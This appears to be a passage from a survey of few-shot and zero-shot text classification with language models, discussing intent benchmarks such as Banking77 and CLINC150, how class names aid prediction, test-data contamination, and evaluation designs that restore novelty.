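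How a language model is asked may also matter. Chakma and colleagues ask it a separate yes-or-no question for each of five relations and record "none" if every reply is "no". Before that, they ask whether the marked items have suitable types, which rules out 86% of the candidate relations. When they instead offered all five relations in a single prompt, the smaller Qwen3 model's score fell from 22.0 to 9.3. BERT-PAIR also did well with separate comparisons. However, the published template for the single prompt also ends by asking for "yes" or "no", which makes no sense for a choice among five relations. If the model received that wording, the comparison is unfair to the single prompt.

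A very small older trial with GPT-4 suggests the same weakness. Alam and colleagues gave the model 30 sentences per setting, a list of five relations and the option "none", but no examples. On TACRED, it found every relation that was present, but half of the relations it reported were wrong in one setting and 73% were wrong in the other. These percentages are very uncertain because only about three of the 30 sentences contained a relation. The models that Chakma and colleagues tested have at most 14 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, so the best current models may do considerably better. The 1-shot prompts in that study also include each relation's name and a description, while the BERT model of 2021 learned each new relation from its examples alone.

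## Whether classes are still unseen for large language models

In the usual test, a class counts as unseen if the researchers kept its labelled examples out of training. For a language model pretrained on a large part of the public web, that leaves two further questions: whether the model has already met the dataset, and whether it already knows the concept behind the class. The answers can differ from class to class, as in these examples:

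| Class | Labelled examples in meta-training | Dataset in the pretraining data | Concept known from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Transaction charged twice", held out from Banking77 | No | Possibly | Yes |
| "Card charged twice", from a bank's unpublished messages | No | No | Yes |
| "K7", an invented code for messages whose second word starts with a vowel | No | No | No |

A class split guarantees only that the held-out classes are absent from meta-training. The researchers who split the dataset don't control the text that a company collected for pretraining, so holding out "transaction charged twice" doesn't remove what a model has learned about double charges from news articles, forums and bank websites.

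The meaning of "zero-shot" has also changed. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, note that some earlier work used the term to mean predicting classes that never occurred in training, whereas most recent work uses it to mean having no examples of the task. Under the newer usage, a test can be zero-shot without any held-out classes.

### What a class name gives away

Language models usually receive class names, so a model that has learned what "refund request" means can sort messages into that class without any examples. The early few-shot networks could not do this because they received only class numbers.

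Xin and colleagues measured how accuracy on Banking77 varies with the number of examples in the prompt. With no examples, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 34.7%. Guessing would score 1.3%, so the class names alone added about 33 points, unless the model had memorised some of the test questions. Accuracy rose to 56.4% with one example, 70.9% with five and 71.8% with ten, then fell to 63.6% with twenty. A selection method chose the examples for each query, and five arbitrary messages would probably have helped less. Class names also matter on FLEX, where UniFew averaged 59.5% without examples or meta-training.

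The clearer a class name is, the more it helps. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 models on MASSIVE, a collection of requests to a voice assistant. For 21 of the models, the most common error was to label a "play music" request as "music query". Models from many developers made this mistake, probably because the two names overlap. The paper also cites earlier work in which using a language model to rewrite unclear intent names raised accuracy by up to 5.2 points on questions about a fantasy cricket game. A zero-shot score therefore partly measures how well the dataset's designers named their classes.

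### How recent studies use intent datasets

Ganesh and colleagues' July 2026 comparison covers open-weight models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters and uses eight of its datasets for zero-shot tests. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that it was an intent classifier, listed every valid label, asked for only the label, and ended with the customer's message. They held out no classes and trained no model on the task. They compared the model's answer with the correct label, ignoring differences such as capitalization and punctuation.

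| Dataset | Intents | Chance level | Average of the models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS (smart-home requests) | 7 | 14.3 | 80.7 | 99.8 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 0.7 | 46.8 | 83.6 |
| MASSIVE | 60 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 71.8 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 1.3 | 38.8 | 70.8 |
| Powerplay11 (fantasy cricket) | 53 | 1.9 | 29.9 | 53.7 |

The averages understate what the models could recognise, because an answer in the wrong format counts as an error. One 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.8% over SNIPS, CLINC150 and Banking77, where random guessing among the valid labels would give about 5%. A small reasoning model scored zero on MASSIVE because it reached the 20-token output limit while still reasoning, before it gave an answer.

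Another weakness is that Ganesh and colleagues used the first 500 test texts for all but the smallest datasets, without checking whether these were representative of Banking77 or CLINC150. Banking77 has an average of 40 test texts per intent. If the file lists them intent by intent, the first 500 cover only about 13 of the 77 intents.

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. Jev is a commercial model that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text, so it cannot give an invalid label. They ran it on full test sets and fixed one prompt template per dataset after trying it on 20 training or validation examples. Jev scored 79.7% on Banking77. On CLINC150, it chose from 151 options, including one for requests outside the dataset's scope, and scored 89.5% overall and 92.1% on requests within scope. It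 identified 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests, and 94.1% of its out-of-scope answers were correct.

Few-shot prompting studies such as Xin and colleagues' don't hold out any classes either, and intent studies that train a model often hold out none. For example, *Few-Shot Query Intent Detection via Relation-Aware Prompt Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its model K examples of every intent it will have to recognise, along with the intents' names.

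For comparison, *DeepOpen* (Song, Naseem and Yuan, 2026) trained classifiers on all the training texts and listed the scores of other fully trained systems. The next table shows the results, including those of Xin and colleagues for the language model Gemma 2. The CLINC150 figures exclude requests outside the dataset's scope.

| System | Labelled examples of the tested intents | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
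|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained classifiers listed by Song and colleagues | Full training set | 94.9 | 98.5 |
| Song and colleagues' own classifiers | Full training set | 94.1 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Ten chosen for each query | 91.6 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | The same ten for every query | 67.7 | 85.2 |
| Jev | None | 79.7 | 92.1 |
| Best open-weight model of Ganesh and colleagues | None | 70.8 | 83.6 |

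Gemma 2 scored 99.0% on 500 test texts, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points. That interval includes the 98.5% that the best trained classifier reached on 4,500 texts, so the result does not establish that ten examples beat full training. The top of the Banking77 ranking is also uncertain. Song and colleagues' system trails the best one by 0.8 points, or about 25 of 3,080 questions, which is about the sampling error of a single score.

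Gemma 2 lost 24 points on Banking77 when every query came with the same ten examples. Wang and Jia offer a possible explanation. In a simplified model of their own selection method, they assume that the prompt succeeds whenever at least one chosen example has the query's label. To the extent that this is true, the search through the labelled texts does much of the classifying, because it narrows the choice to a few plausible intents before the language model picks one.

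None of these scores comes from the strongest language models of late 2026. Ganesh and colleagues summarise the IntentGrasp benchmark, which recast 49 intent datasets as multiple-choice questions. All 20 frontier models tested, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, scored below 60% F1. *RuleChef* (2026) reports over 98% for the open-weight model Kimi-K2 on 200 Banking77 questions, which cover only 25 of the 77 intents. Neither result shows how a frontier model would do on the full Banking77 test.

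### Test questions in the training data

CLINC150 dates from 2019 and Banking77 from 2020, and anyone can download both with their labels. Developers of later models may have included them in the training data, deliberately or not. Neither Song and colleagues nor Deußer and colleagues could rule this out.

Li and Flanigan distinguish two forms of the problem. In test-data contamination, the training data contain the test examples and their labels. In task contamination, the training data contain other labelled examples of the same task, so the model has been trained on a task that the test treats as new. Training on a customer's question without its label is less serious, because the text alone doesn't reveal which label the question has in the dataset.

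Li and Flanigan tested 12 language models, from early GPT-3 versions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset came out before the developers collected the model's training data. In the other 56, it came out afterwards. Models beat the majority baseline, which gives every text the most common label, significantly more often when the dataset came out first.

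They also asked the models to write training examples for each task. The GPT-3 version davinci-001 produced examples for 3 of the 16 tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 13. After they excluded every combination of model and dataset with such a sign of contamination, 51 combinations remained in which the dataset was newer than the model's training data. The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these.

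To check whether newer datasets were simply harder, Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models and found that a conventionally trained model's accuracy was unrelated to the year of release. Their evidence still has weaknesses. Several open models scored near the majority baseline on old datasets too, so their failures on new ones may only mean that the models were weak. Asking models for examples is also a loose test, because the output did not have to match real training data and a capable model might invent a plausible example.

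A search through the additional training data of two models, Alpaca and Vicuna, found 33 examples of one inference task in Vicuna's data. Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on that task than LLaMA, the model it was built from. But Alpaca gained 24.2 points on a different task, even though the search found no examples of it. The study is good evidence that contamination was widespread in models up to 2023, but it doesn't show how many points contamination added.

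### How much contamination raises scores

Later researchers measured the effect by leaking test data on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 42.5% on six reasoning benchmarks after training on about 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of each benchmark. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, also reports a substantial effect from adding complete test sets late in training.

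Accidental overlap seems to matter less. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) tests the effect of deleting training passages that share 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark. English scores fell only slightly, and one of the French models did better without the passages. *HRM-Text* (2026) compares test questions that overlap with the training data to different degrees. Overlap gave a significant advantage on only one benchmark, for the larger of two models, and the advantage was no longer significant when overlap meant 20 matching tokens instead of 13.

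Searches for identical strings miss paraphrases and texts in a different format, so these results could understate the effect. The results also don't cover intent classification, and the size of any effect on Banking77 is unknown. The models tested without examples seem unlikely to have memorised every Banking77 test label, because they scored 70.8% and 79.7%, and a model that could recall all the labels would score close to 100%.

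### Tests that make the material new again

Researchers have four main ways to restore some novelty. Each removes a different kind of prior knowledge:

| Test | Model may have seen the test items | Model may know the concept | Model gets a meaningful class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data newer than the training cutoff | No | Yes | Usually |
| Private data | No, if the data stay private | Yes | Usually |
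| Invented categories | No | No, if the category is truly new | Depends on the design |
| Arbitrary symbols as class names | Yes, if the texts are public | Yes | No |

The first approach compares accuracy on data from before and after the model's training cutoff. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) does this for language models that infer race from names. The correct answers come from North Carolina's public voter file, which the models may have seen in training. Voters who registered after the cutoff cannot appear in earlier copies of the file. For a Claude Haiku model with training data up to July 2025, the researchers excluded voters who registered in the following month as a buffer, which left 675 later voters. The model labelled 81.5% of them and 82.6% of the earlier voters correctly, and the confidence interval excludes a drop of more than 5 points.

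This is fairly strong evidence that memorised voter records don't explain the result. But the racial categories are old and most of the names are familiar, so the test doesn't measure how the model would handle a new category. A bank would have the same problem if it tested a model on this month's messages about lost cards.

Similar performance before and after the cutoff can also be hard to interpret. *Test of Time* (2025) extends the comparison to eight reasoning and general-purpose models and 26 months of mathematics and physics questions, and finds no drop after the cutoff. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) finds no consistent drop on recent exams either. The older questions may have given the models no advantage, or the comparison may not be sensitive enough to reveal one. A drop would be ambiguous too, since newer questions can be harder.

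*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that a dataset unseen at its creation may be partly contaminated a few months later. The paper's own test questions and answers stayed off the public web until the benchmark's formal release, which prevents contamination only in models trained before then.

Keeping test data private avoids this, but outsiders then can't check the results. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) describes this trade-off between reproducible public tests and protected private ones. Companies often have to keep their data private. Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026), in *The Hidden States Cookbook*, worked with a firm whose chatbot answers questions about manufacturing procurement. Privacy rules and contracts prevented the firm from sharing its customers' conversations, so the researchers used Banking77 as a stand-in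 and added artificial greetings and off-topic remarks. Their best trained classifiers reached an F1 of 90.8 on the original questions and 90.3 on the noisy ones. These scores suggest that the added remarks do little harm, but they don't measure how well the classifiers would sort real questions about suppliers and parts.

Invented material is more likely to be new to a model, but researchers often invent only the words and not the classes. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could sort made-up words into grammatical groups. GPT-5.4 and two other models correctly sorted all 40 made-up verbs, 20 of transfer and 20 of motion, and 90% to 100% of the made-up adjectives. The models had never seen these words, but they probably knew the grammatical groups well, and the sentences around each verb indicated its meaning.

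Wang, Jiang and Linzen (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, used a method similar to meta-training to teach models to learn new words. The model is given a few sentences in which a placeholder stands for the new word, and must write another sentence that uses it. After training on many words, pretrained models were better at telling new words apart. The placeholder hides the word's spelling, but a reader who knows English can often guess the ordinary word it replaces, and a language model might too.

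### Replacing class names with symbols

Similarly, a tester can hide the class names by keeping the texts but replacing each name with a meaningless label that stays the same throughout the prompt. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), for example, replaces news topics with labels such as "river", "stone" or "cloud". The label "river" doesn't indicate which topic it stands for, so without examples the model can only guess.

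*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this method to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the label names. Each prompt contains twelve examples of two everyday concepts, such as animals and foods, and has four versions that differ only in their labels. The labels are symbols such as "foo" and "bar", rare words such as "zorp" and "quil", the true names, or the true names swapped, so that animals are labeled "food". An answer counts as correct if it follows the labels in the examples.

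The true and exchanged names make a simple calculation possible. Define the margin as the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. If the examples contribute e to the margin and the meaning of the names contributes m, then

margin with true names = e + m,

margin with exchanged names = e − m.

If the contributions of the examples (e) and the names (m) add up, e is half the sum of the two margins and m is half their difference. Margins of 5 and 1, for example, would give e = 3 and m = 2.

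The experiments showed that a model's mechanism for retrieving a label from its examples still works when the labels are meaningless symbols. With true names, the model uses more of the network. When the researchers removed most of the layers that process each token separately, the log-odds of the right label fell by 3.8 nats with true names, which divides the odds by about 45. With symbols they fell by only 1.1 nats, which divides the odds by about 3. So names carry information that the examples do not replace, at least in these two-class problems. The study doesn't measure how much accuracy an intent classifier would lose without names.

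A model can still recognize a concept when a symbol replaces its name. Given five complaints about double charges under the label "K7", it can work out that K7 means double charges and then use everything it has learned about them. Only a new category rules this out. The same study first identified its mechanism using such categories, which have arbitrary labels and depend on surface patterns in the text. This kind of test comes closest to measuring learning from examples alone, but its categories are nothing like those a help desk uses.

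### Whether prior knowledge should count

Some researchers see no reason to exclude prior knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that in-context learning works when a model already has enough knowledge to generalise from a few examples. On this view, prior knowledge makes few-shot learning possible. Ganesh and colleagues find zero-shot classification appealing because one general model can do a task without any training data for it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately use the meaning of intent names, because users' intents change over time and it is hard to collect enough labels while they are still useful.

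The bank has good reason to agree, because it wants its software to sort future messages correctly. A new employee would also use what they already know about cards and refunds. A test with meaningless codes and artificial categories would underestimate how well either the employee or the software could do the job.

But this argument covers only knowledge that will also help with the user's own messages. Knowing what a double charge is will help at any bank, but remembering the labels of the Banking77 test questions will help only on that test. Contamination therefore makes a score misleading even for someone who cares only about usefulness. The model may also have no prior knowledge of a category. If the bank calls a category "route to team B", the model can't tell from the name which messages belong there and has to rely entirely on the examples.

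Whether to hide the class names therefore depends on the claim. Someone who claims that a model learns new classes from five examples has to show that the accuracy comes from the examples rather than the names. If the claim is only that the model sorts customers' messages well, the names can stay, but the evaluation should use messages that the model cannot have seen.

A tester with unpublished messages can check both claims by running the same episodes three ways. Suppose a model scores 70% on 5-way episodes with names and no examples, 85% with names and examples, and 60% with examples and codes in place of names. On similar episodes, a bank should then expect about 85% if its category names are clear, with the examples contributing 15 points, and closer to 60% if the names are uninformative.
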